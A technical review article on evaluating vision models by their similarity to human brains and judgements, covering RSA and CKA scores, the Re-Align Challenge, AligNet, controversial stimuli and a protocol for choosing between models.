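*A Neurobiological Evaluation Metric for Neural Network Model Search* (Blanchard, RichardWebster and colleagues, 2018) proposed selecting networks by their similarity to the human brain. Its metric is an RSA score that compares a network's responses to 92 images with fMRI recordings of IT cortex, averaged over four people who saw the same images.

Researchers trained 95 versions of PredNet, a network that learns by predicting the next frame of a video, with randomly chosen settings such as the learning rate and filter size. They then tested the networks on two tasks. The first was predicting the next frame of new driving videos. The second was finding an unfamiliar object among 50 images after its lighting, colour or viewing angle had changed. Guessing succeeds 2% of the time on the second task.

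| Networks | Similarity to the brain | Object matching | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most brain-like | 0.178 | 45.9% | 0.009 |
| All 95 | 0.106 | 36.7% | 0.092 |
| Ten least brain-like | −0.008 | 13% | 0.314 |

Brain similarity had a rank correlation of 0.575 with matching accuracy. The ten most brain-like networks scored 1.3 standard deviations above average on brain similarity, so the selection formula predicts that their matching accuracy would be about 0.75 standard deviations above average. The actual figure was 0.69 standard deviations, so the formula fits this result well.

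However, the ten least brain-like networks had 35 times the prediction error of the ten most brain-like, so some of them had probably failed to train properly. Brain similarity may mostly have separated these failures from the rest, and it could be much less useful for picking the best of the successful networks. Prediction error also correlated more strongly with matching accuracy (−0.79) than brain similarity did, and measuring it requires no brain recordings.

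The metric's advantage was speed. During training, brain similarity settled after about 33 epochs on average and matching accuracy after 66.5, while prediction error typically kept falling for all 150. Blanchard and colleagues calculated afterwards that stopping runs based on brain similarity would have saved 67% of the training time. A simple cut-off would have kept only 13 of the 95 networks, including the best one on both tasks. But they derived the cut-off from the same 95 networks, so this does not show how well it would work on new ones.

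Leaderboards such as Brain-Score have since let researchers choose a brain-like model without training anything. Researchers also still look for training methods that raise the score. Mehta and Bonner trained hundreds of networks on different sets of labels and suggest that coarse labels could lead to AI with more human-like perception.

The study's best result is probably not just the luckiest of many attempts. The study chose each network's layer using 370 THINGS objects and scored it on the other 1,484. Coarse labels also matched or beat the usual 1,000 classes in three larger architectures.

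### Twenty models chosen to agree

The Blue Team track of the 2026 Re-Align Challenge shows how selecting models for their score can go wrong. Teams had to choose the 20 of 141 vision models with the highest mean CKA on a set of images that Re-Align kept hidden. The score compared models with other models, not with people, so a set could win even if all its models represented the world in the same non-human way.

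There are about 10²⁴ possible sets of 20 models. Teams searched them by calculating CKA on a proxy dataset of their own images, hoping the result would carry over to the hidden images. Re-Align's *Architecture-Homogeneous Model Selection for Representational Alignment* describes a team that used 500 images from each of two proxy datasets, Imagenette, which contains ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, and CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 classes. The team started with the most similar pair of models, kept adding whichever model raised the average most, and then tried swapping models. It repeated the search from hundreds of random starting points.

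| Set of 20 models | Imagenette | CIFAR-100 | Hidden images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed architectures, optimised on Imagenette | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Attention-based, optimised on both proxies | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Vision transformers, chosen by hand | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Similar convolutional networks and hybrids | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The mixed set fell from 0.96 to 0.68, for at least two reasons. The search favoured models that happened to agree on those 500 images, so some of that agreement was bound to disappear on other images. Imagenette also makes most models look alike, because nearly all of them separate its ten classes. The team's hand-picked set fell by only 0.06, which suggests that the optimisation caused a good part of the larger drop, although the sets also differ in architecture.

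The order of the sets is more worrying than the drop. The set with the highest Imagenette score came last on the hidden images, and the hand-picked set beat two the team had optimised. With only four sets, this could be partly luck, but it is what we would expect if heavy optimisation on Imagenette had mostly exploited peculiarities of that dataset.

The team concluded that models with similar architectures agree more reliably across image sets. It suggested that convolutional networks and transformers agree about ten easy classes but diverge when the images require finer distinctions. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin, because the best set of models includes several hybrids that combine convolution with attention, and the team submitted it after seeing the scores of earlier sets.

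The winning entry scored 0.7587, ahead of 0.7508 for the next team and 0.5557 for the organisers' baseline. Its report, Re-Align's *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph*, treats the models as points in a graph, weights the line between each pair by their CKA, and searches for the 20 models with the greatest total weight between them. The team calculated CKA at two image resolutions and combined several search methods, including two million steps of simulated annealing.

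Which set ranked higher depended on the resolution. A set of mostly lightweight convolutional networks scored 0.675 on the first proxy and 0.649 on the second, while a set of larger ResNet-family networks scored 0.697 and 0.631. The team submitted both, and the lightweight set won by 0.7587 to 0.7363. With only the first proxy, the team would have preferred the larger networks.

Both sets of models scored higher on the hidden images than on either proxy, so selection does not always lead to a visible drop. The hidden images may have produced higher CKA values for most models, which would mask any loss from over-optimisation. A change in score between two image sets is therefore a poor measure of the Goodhart effect unless researchers also know how much unselected models' scores would have changed.

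The winners had expected vision transformers to agree most, but the best set of transformers reached only 0.49 and 0.39 on the proxies. The winners suggest that lightweight networks have too little capacity to develop distinct representations, so they arrive at similar ones. In *Dogs aren't Cars*, they add that CKA on varied images largely rewards shared competence at the task. The competition did not isolate the effect of capacity, and the winning set includes VGG-11, which is simple but has over 130 million parameters. Whatever the cause, treating mutual CKA as a sign of a universal way to represent the world would lead to recommending small convolutional networks.

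### The same score, with very different abilities

Training a model on human judgements can raise its score while damaging the model. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of fitting a linear transformation to the THINGS triplets. One was ordinary linear probing, and the other also rewarded the transformation for preserving which ImageNet images were close to each other in the original model.

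They then tested two abilities that the fitting had not targeted, learning to classify images from five examples per class and detecting anomalies. Anomaly detection was scored by how often the detector rated an unusual image as more anomalous than a normal one. The table gives the results for a large CLIP model, averaged over several datasets.

| Version of CLIP | Odd-one-out accuracy | Classification from five examples | Anomaly detection |
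|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.71% | 67.71% | 90.16% |
| Fitted to human choices only | 60.13% | 47.62% | 92.79% |
| Fitted, with neighbours preserved | 60.05% | 69.91% | 95.19% |

The two fitted versions score almost the same on human-likeness, but one has a classification accuracy 22 percentage points higher than the other. A leaderboard based on odd-one-out accuracy would put the worse classifier slightly ahead.

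The THINGS triplets explain much of this. Most contain three quite different objects, so people's choices depend on broad categories, and fitting a model to those choices does little to preserve finer distinctions. After the simple fit, only 12.2% of ImageNet images kept the same nearest neighbour, compared with 76.3% when the fit was also designed to preserve neighbours. Some of the finer information may remain after the simple fit, but a classifier with only five examples can hardly use it if it takes up very little of the space.

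Even the better method did not help every model on every task. Two CLIP models trained on the LAION image collections lost up to 1.1 points of accuracy on CIFAR-100 and on a set of textures. Networks trained only on ImageNet improved at sorting images into broad groups but gained almost nothing on the other classification tasks and did not improve at anomaly detection.

### Training the whole network

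*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) changes the networks themselves instead of transforming a finished layer. Its method, AligNet, first fits a large image/text model to the THINGS judgements. It then uses this teacher model to generate judgements for ten million triplets of ImageNet images, and trains other models to reproduce them. A penalty keeps the weights of these other models close to their original values.

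Models trained with AligNet classified images better from a single example per class in 32 of 40 cases across ten datasets. Accuracy also rose when the test images came from different subgroups than the training images. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by as much as 9.5 points. The models' uncertainty also became more closely correlated with human response times, although AligNet does not train on them. On triplets from very different categories, this correlation rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

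Some of the improvement in human-likeness comes from the teacher's general quality. AligNet raised the THINGS score of a standard vision transformer trained on ImageNet from 34.9% to 60.5%. Learning from the same teacher without the fit to human judgements raised it to 47.5%, about half of the gain. The teacher's general quality matters less for stronger models. For DINOv2, copying the unfitted teacher lowered the score slightly, while the full method raised it from 51.2% to 62.1%. Comparing models before and after AligNet therefore cannot show on its own how much of their better classification comes from human judgements and how much from a good teacher.

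Training also removed most of the differences between the models' scores. The seven models ranged from 34.8% to 51.2% on THINGS before AligNet and from 59.4% to 62.5% after it, with no statistically significant differences left. On a new set of triplets from broadly different categories, the largest ImageNet transformer went from last place to first. Once many developers train on human judgements, a model's place on a leaderboard based on similar judgements will depend more on whether it had this training than on how close its architecture or original training method naturally brings it to people.

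### Which human judgements help?

The type of judgement matters as much as the amount. In *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained models on NIGHTS, a collection of 20,000 triplets of computer-generated images. Each triplet has a reference image and two variations, which all show roughly the same thing but differ in pose, layout, colour or the number of objects. People judged which variation was more like the reference, and the collection includes only triplets on which they all agreed.

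Counting improved most consistently, with smaller errors in 35 of 36 comparisons. Depth estimation improved in 27 of 36, and dividing an image into its objects improved in 16 of 20. The trained models were also better at finding a particular item of clothing in a shop's photographs. For CLIP, the first result was correct in 8.6% of searches, up from 4.6%.

Classification of ordinary photographs did not improve, and performance fell on tasks that require fine distinctions between similar-looking categories. DINOv2 also became worse at outlining objects in the Pascal VOC photographs. Sundaram and colleagues think NIGHTS helps because it covers the visual properties that many practical tasks require. This focus on visual properties could also explain the losses, since two birds can look alike but belong to different species.

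Training on the same number of THINGS triplets instead made counting and clothing retrieval worse overall. This result may not contradict the gains from AligNet, because the methods and tests differ. AligNet uses a teacher model to produce millions of new judgements and keeps the weights near their original values, and its main tests involve classification. Broad judgements about kinds of objects may well help a model learn new categories without helping it count.

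Garcia and Isik (2025), in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, collected 49,484 odd-one-out judgements of three-second videos of two people interacting. They trained on 200 videos and tested on 50 others. Their objective combines a penalty for disagreeing with individual human choices and an RSA score that compares the model's distances with people's, so the model is trained partly on the kind of score researchers use to rank models.

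Training raised the share of variance in human similarity judgements that V-JEPA 2.1 explained on new videos from 5.8% to 16.5%, with a noise ceiling of 21.3%. Training on individual choices alone reached 15.8%, and training on RSA alone reached 13.1%. Directly optimising RSA, the evaluation formula, was therefore not the best way to raise the score on new videos, though the RSA term entered the training only six times per epoch.

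Several other abilities improved. A simple classifier using the trained model recognised interactions between moving geometric shapes with 81% accuracy, up from 55% before training. The shapes have no faces or bodies, so the model cannot have relied on the same visual details as in the training videos. A scene's emotional tone, energy and power relations also became easier to read from the model's representations, but whether people were communicating became slightly harder to read. Recognition of ordinary actions rose from 78.2% to 80.3% for V-JEPA 2.1 and stayed the same for TimeSformer, another video model.

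### Do these gains vindicate the score?

The best reason to think that human-likeness scores carry real information is that models trained to raise them also improve on tasks they weren't trained for. If the models had learned only the quirks of a set of triplets, we would not expect them to count objects better or to understand the movements of abstract shapes. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) reports that such models also help identify, from brain recordings, what people saw.

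Control experiments show that extra training on an arbitrary set of similarities can't explain the benefits. When Muttenthaler and colleagues replaced the human choices with deliberately wrong ones, the resulting transformation either changed nothing or clearly harmed the model on other tasks. Garcia and Isik trained a model to copy similarities between written captions of the videos instead of human judgements. That model matched people less well and did not show the same gains on four of the five social and emotional qualities.

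But these results mainly support using human judgements as training data, not choosing the model with the highest score. The two versions of CLIP had equal scores but very different classification accuracy. The judgements helped one of them because its training also protected information that the score ignores. Evidence for using the score to select among ordinary models has to come from models that weren't trained on it. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite one such result, by Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths, who found that models with more human-like representations were more robust at learning from few examples.

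A model's score can also rise even though the model still misses something the human data leave out. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) took models that predict each participant's brain responses and trained them on either the group's similarity judgements or that participant's own. Training on group judgements brought the models closer to human perception, but they still failed to reproduce how people's judgements relate to one another. Models trained on each participant's own judgements did reproduce these relationships and gave the best match overall. A leaderboard that uses pooled judgements would not show whether a model reproduces them.

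### Has anyone gamed a leaderboard?

None of these studies documents anyone gaming a human-likeness leaderboard, but they were not designed to look for it, so this is only weak evidence that it has never happened. The Re-Align teams optimised their scores as hard as they could, but that was the task, and the competition's leaderboard compares models with other models, not with humans.

The Re-Align competition received 81 attempts on its Blue Team track and returned a score for each on the same hidden images. A team that submits repeatedly can use the scores to learn which kinds of models do well on those images without seeing them. The same would be true of any human-likeness leaderboard that allows many submissions and reports exact scores.

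Cheating on such a leaderboard would not be difficult, because the THINGS judgements are public and a developer could hide a transformation fitted to them inside the model. Training on human judgements is legitimate if the developer discloses it, but nobody can tell from the score alone whether it happened. A developer who builds on one of the AligNet models, which are free to download, may also enter a model without knowing that it owes its high rank to human judgements.

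## Which checks make a ranking more trustworthy?

Researchers designed most of the proposed checks to catch one kind of failure each, so a ranking that passes one check can still fail another. Changing the stimuli is the check tested in the most experiments.

### Images on which the models disagree

If two models make nearly the same predictions for a set of images, human data on those images cannot show which model is better. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, therefore created images on which models disagree. For two classifiers A and B and two digits such as 7 and 3, they started with random noise and adjusted the pixels to raise

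min{ p(A sees 7), 1 − p(A sees 3), p(B sees 3), 1 − p(B sees 7) }.

This is high only if model A detects a 7 and no 3 with high confidence, and model B does the reverse. People cannot agree with both models, so their answers are always evidence against at least one.

Thirty people judged 720 such images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits. Over the whole set, a generative model, which learns what each digit looks like instead of only how to tell digits apart, predicted their judgements best. On the ordinary digits alone, it did worse than the standard classifiers. In a second experiment, with 60 people and small photographs, a hybrid of the two approaches did best overall, but a standard classifier pretrained on ImageNet did best on the ordinary photographs. Golan and colleagues point out that a true model of human recognition should do best on both kinds of image.

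Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022) extended the method from classifications to representations in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, using pairs of computer-generated faces. They compared six networks that shared an architecture but were trained on different tasks. One learned to classify objects, two to identify faces, and two to compress and reconstruct faces. The sixth learned inverse rendering, which here means recovering the settings of the 3D face model that produced an image.

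To find useful faces, they let each network in turn play the part of the human participant. They measured its advantage, which is how well a second copy of that network, trained from different starting weights, predicted its judgements, minus how well the best rival did. They then adjusted the faces to maximise the average of

−exp(−10 · advantage).

An advantage of 0.3 contributes −0.05, whereas an advantage of −0.1, meaning a rival wins, contributes −2.7. The search therefore concentrates on cases where the evaluation would pick the wrong network. In simulations, testing with the resulting faces identified the source network more often than testing with random faces, especially when the data were noisy.

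Ninety people, 30 for each kind of stimulus set, then arranged face pairs by how different the two faces looked. Neither random faces nor a set designed to cover the full range from identical to very different faces produced a clear winner. Human judgements of the designed set were very consistent, and all six networks came close to the noise ceiling, so a researcher who used only this set could have concluded that all six were excellent models. On the controversial faces, the inverse-rendering network beat the other five, and it won again on a second controversial set.

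Golan and colleagues acknowledge that this network had an unfair advantage because it had learned to invert the same face model that generated the test images. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, with 864 people and three families of faces: computer-generated faces seen from the front, the same kind of faces in varied poses, and photorealistic faces from a different generator.

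Within a family, controversial pairs mostly widened the gaps without changing the order. With varied poses, for example, inverse rendering's lead over the network that reconstructed synthetic faces grew from 0.07 to 0.31 (a difference in transformed correlations). But the winner changed between families. Inverse rendering shared the lead on the posed synthetic faces with a network that reconstructed photographs, while a network trained to identify people in photographs was the best overall on the photorealistic faces. When Guo and colleagues pooled all the conditions, three networks were statistically tied for first.

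Controversial stimuli can reveal differences between models that don't show up with random stimuli, but the top-ranked model may come first on only one kind of image. A low score on these stimuli also doesn't measure a model's quality in absolute terms, because the researchers chose the images to be difficult for the particular models being tested.

### When disagreement does not break the tie

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. The study searched for images with a pretrained image generator instead of changing pixels directly, so that the results would contain object-like forms. Sixty people then took part in a test of 1,008 images, and ten of them saw each image and chose between the two categories that the models had assigned to it.

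Each classifier matched people's choices on the images aimed at it between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, and no pair of classifiers differed significantly. The majority choice of the other participants was right at least 85% of the time.

The average had to be 50% because two classifiers disagree about each image, so a person who agrees with one disagrees with the other. But an individual classifier could have scored far higher at the expense of its rivals. In a simulation where one of the four determined the human answers, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%, which shows that the method could have detected a clear winner. With real people, none of the four stood out, even on images that all ten people had put in the same category.

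The same images were easier for classifiers that they did not target. Each of the four classifiers matched people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on images aimed at the other three, and 17 other robust classifiers averaged about 67% on the full set. Reusing a controversial set to rank a new classifier can therefore mislead, because the new classifier would gain more than 15 points just because the images did not target it. A fair comparison needs new images aimed equally at every candidate.

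### Comparing the model with another person

A score of 0.4 could be poor or excellent, depending on how similar two people are by the same measure. The NeuroAI Turing Test, which Feather and colleagues proposed, requires that a model's behaviour and internal representations differ from an organism's no more than individuals normally differ from each other.

For representations, the researcher chooses a measure and collects two sets of distances:

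- between every pair of individuals
- between the model and every individual

A statistical test then compares the two sets of distances. The model passes if the test finds no significant difference and the model's distances are not systematically larger. Each distance needs a correction for noise, because unreliable recordings make both people and models look more different than they are.

Using the similarity between animals as a reference can show that a benchmark has little left to measure. Feather and colleagues report that models reach about 90% of that similarity on common recordings from macaque IT cortex, and nearly 90% in mouse visual cortex. They recommend new benchmarks for these areas over small improvements on the old ones. The gap is still wide in other areas, such as the dorsomedial frontal cortex of monkeys.

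A model can pass this test because there are too few data to reject it. With two monkeys and a symmetric measure, there is one distance between the animals and one from the model to each animal. Even if both model distances are larger, that order would occur by chance one time in three, so a test at the usual 5% level can never reject the model. More animals give the test more power, but the distances are not independent, since each animal contributes to several of them. The test also does not rank the models that pass, and its result depends on the measure, as shown by Höfling and colleagues' results for linear predictivity and RSA.

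The same comparison can be made using behaviour, without brain recordings. Reznik and colleagues found that two people agreed on 81.3% of the controversial images they had both seen, while the 17 additional classifiers agreed with individual people on 67.3%. This gap shows that the classifiers would be outliers among people, rather than resembling some individuals while differing from the average person. They also agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, so they did not share a single non-human way of classifying the images.

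### The narrowest mapping that works between animals

*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* proposes comparing models with brains using the narrowest class of mappings that still works between animals. Since nobody can search all possible classes, the study compares a few known ones. A good class should accurately predict a brain area in one animal from the same area in another, without making different areas look alike.

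The study first tests this on copies of one network trained from different starting weights. Linear regression predicts one copy's activations from another's only moderately well in the middle layers. The nonlinear step at the end of each layer causes this, since the copies are almost linearly related just before it. A mapping that undoes this step, applies a linear map and then reapplies the step predicts much better and separates the layers better. A large neural network is a more flexible mapping, but it predicts only about as well and separates the layers less clearly.

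In recordings from 31 mice, an approximate version of the three-step mapping again predicts best. In human fMRI data it has no advantage, perhaps because each voxel pools too many neurons. The best candidate for fMRI is the usual mapping, ordinary regression with a penalty, rather than a narrower one.

Also predicting the model from the brain changes how models compare. If a model is to pass as another individual, its features should be predictable from the brain too. Suppose a brain area has ten features. Model G has the same ten, and model H has those ten plus ten unrelated ones.

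| Model | Model predicts brain | Brain predicts model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| H | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Two-way regression penalises model features that are unrelated to the brain area, which one-way regression misses. It would therefore detect when a developer has raised a score by adding units that the network does not use, at least if the brain area does not contain those units' features.

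The study found such a difference in real models. Regression from model to brain hardly separated networks with a brain-like spatial layout from networks without one, while regression from brain to model separated them strongly and favoured networks with a moderate spatial constraint. Earlier evidence that these networks best predict how visual cortex is laid out gives the result some independent support.

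However, the reverse direction is vulnerable to incomplete recordings. If the electrodes pick up only five of the ten features in the example, the recordings can predict only half of model G, although G is perfect. A poorer model with just those five features would score 1 in both directions and beat G. The paper names the sampling of neurons as a problem for future work.

### A region's similarity to all the others

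Two models can match V1 equally well and still differ in how they relate to the rest of the visual system. Höfling and colleagues test for such differences with alignment pattern analysis. They take the model layer that best matches a region and score it against all 19 regions in their benchmark. As a reference, they score one person's recordings from that region against the same 19 regions in other people. They then compute the correlation between the two sets of scores.

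An invented example with three regions shows what this adds. FFC is a late visual region that includes areas responsive to faces.

| System compared with other people's brains | V1 | V4 | FFC | Correlation with the brain's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person's V1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | |
| Model J | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Model K | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.5 |

The two models tie on V1, but K resembles FFC even more than it resembles V1. So K probably has a rich set of features that partly match many brain areas, and is a poor model of V1 in particular.

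The reference patterns were stable across the ten participants and differed between regions. For six regions, they also resembled the pattern of physical connections between regions more closely than chance would predict. The connection data came from scans of 1,065 other people.

Models that were tied on ordinary RSA scores had clearly different patterns. Höfling and colleagues then kept only the models that were equivalent to the best one on both the score and the pattern. This greatly reduced the number of candidates in most regions. It also excluded the V-JEPA 2 video models from most regions, although that family had the highest overall scores. No model reproduced the patterns as well as another person's brain did. The researchers suggest treating high-scoring models that fail the check as useful predictors of brain activity, without assuming they compute as the brain does.

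The pattern correlation cannot replace the ordinary score. In the example, a model with scores of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01 would also have a pattern correlation of 1, despite matching nothing well. The comparison may also be biased in favour of brains, because fMRI blurs neighbouring regions together, so a recording from V1 contains some activity from V2. A perfect model of V1 alone would lack that V2 activity and might therefore fail to reproduce the pattern. The analysis shows that the tied models differ, but it is weaker evidence that the surviving models are the right ones. Establishing that would require testing whether the analysis can identify a known model.

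### Combining several measures

Averaging several metrics lets the one with the widest spread dominate, as happened on Brain-Score. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026), which extends *Measuring the Measures*, instead combines metrics using similarity network fusion, a method from genetics.

Each metric produces a network that links every model to the others, with stronger links between more similar models. The method repeatedly updates each metric's network using the average of the other metrics' networks, passing information mainly through each model's five nearest neighbours. Links that several metrics support become stronger, and weak links that only one metric supports fade. Finally, the method averages the networks into one.

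On 35 vision models, the combined measure separated the six families with a d′ of 12.42, compared with 3.95 for RSA, the best single metric. A plain average scored far lower than the combined measure. The combined measure also grouped self-supervised models together regardless of architecture. On human fMRI data, it separated brain regions with a d′ of 21.45, nearly five times that of the best single metric.

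These gains are probably smaller than they look. Passing information between near neighbours makes tight groups tighter even if combining the metrics adds no information. Applying the same process to copies of a single metric would show how much of the gain comes from combining different metrics. Fusion also cannot remove an error that the metrics share, such as one caused by a confound in the images, and will reinforce it.

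The method has not been tested for ranking models by human-likeness. It compares models with models and brain regions with brain regions, and a clear separation of families does not show which family is closest to people. Wu and colleagues recommend the method for finding broad groups and the individual metrics for explaining what the groups have in common.

Wu and colleagues' single-metric results also show that the choice of which metrics to include is unsettled. In their fMRI analysis, strict metrics such as soft matching separated brain regions better than linear regression did. The inter-animal study found the opposite with the same fMRI collection. Its regression penalised large weights, whereas Wu and colleagues used unpenalised regression, which can predict new images badly when there are many voxels and only 1,000 images. The two studies also chose different regions and emphasised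 different measures of separation. Until someone repeats both analyses with the same settings, neither result is a good reason to drop one kind of metric.

### Changing the features and watching behaviour

All the scores so far are correlations, so a model may match people through features that merely accompany the ones people use. An intervention can test this by changing an image and checking whether people's responses change as the model predicts.

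Most of the evidence comes from adversarially trained networks. Reznik and colleagues cite experiments in which images optimised to control such a network's outputs or internal activity also shifted human judgements and the responses of monkey visual cortex. In one recent study, adversarially trained networks gave stronger control over neurons than ordinary networks did. These effects are better evidence of shared features than a high correlation on photographs, because an accidental confound in the photographs would be unlikely to produce them.

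But a model can pass such a test by sharing only some features with people. The same kind of network did no better than chance when Reznik and colleagues looked for cases where it disagreed with other robust networks. An image can move both a network and a person towards "dog" even if they draw the boundary around dogs in different places.

Interventions also need a baseline for comparison, as Feather and colleagues argue about the background swaps of Malhotra and Bowers. Predicting one monkey's inferior temporal (IT) cortex responses from another's, with the same change of background, would show how much a good model's score should drop.

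A researcher can also change the model by removing the features that produce its match with people, then see whether its answers change. If they don't, the match came from activity that the model does not use, like the units with no outgoing weights described earlier. For now, this test is only a reasonable proposal, because it is based on the algebra and not on a study of ranked models.

### A protocol for choosing between two models

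Suppose a researcher has to choose between models A and B.

1. Fix the pipeline before looking at the scores. Write down the layer rule, image size, distance, centring and treatment of noise, as well as the smallest difference that would change the decision. This step is only sensible. There is good evidence that such choices can reverse an order, but that does not prove that deciding early leads to a better model, and a bad pipeline stays bad if it is fixed in advance.

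2. Report several metrics, with an interval for the difference between A and B. RSA and two-way regression are a better pair than RSA and CKA, which mostly agree. Reznik and colleagues resampled both people and images, and used the same resamples for every model, so that variation shared by the models cancelled out. The evidence that metrics disagree is strong. The intervals are standard statistics, and they cover only sampling error, not a flawed metric.

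3. Run model recovery. Generate answers from A and then from B, and count how often the pipeline picks the right one. The noise should match that of real people, since Avitan and Golan stress that recovery rates are not realistic without a calibrated noise model. The two error rates matter separately. If the pipeline picks A in 95% of simulations when A is the source but also in 40% when B is, a win for A multiplies the odds in its favour by only 2.4. If the second figure is 5%, it multiplies them by 19. This step has good evidence behind it, because simulations have exposed wrong winners that accuracy alone did not reveal.

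4. If recovery is poor, add images on which A and B disagree. Use more than one source of images, aim the search equally at both models, and keep a set of ordinary images. The face experiments support this step, and they also show why one source is not enough.

5. Keep some stimuli hidden until the end, and score each model on them once. In the Re-Align competition, a set of models that looked best on a team's own images came last on the hidden ones. That supports the step, although the competition compared models with each other and not with people. Choosing hidden stimuli of a different kind from the ones used in development is sensible but less well tested.

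6. Test the behaviour that matters directly. If the model has to recognise new categories from a few examples, measure that. This step has the clearest evidence, since two versions of CLIP with almost equal human-likeness scores differed by 22 percentage points on exactly that task.

If model A has the higher similarity score but model B does the task better, a developer should choose B. A neuroscientist who wants to explain how people do the task also needs brain comparisons and interventions, because B may do it differently from people.
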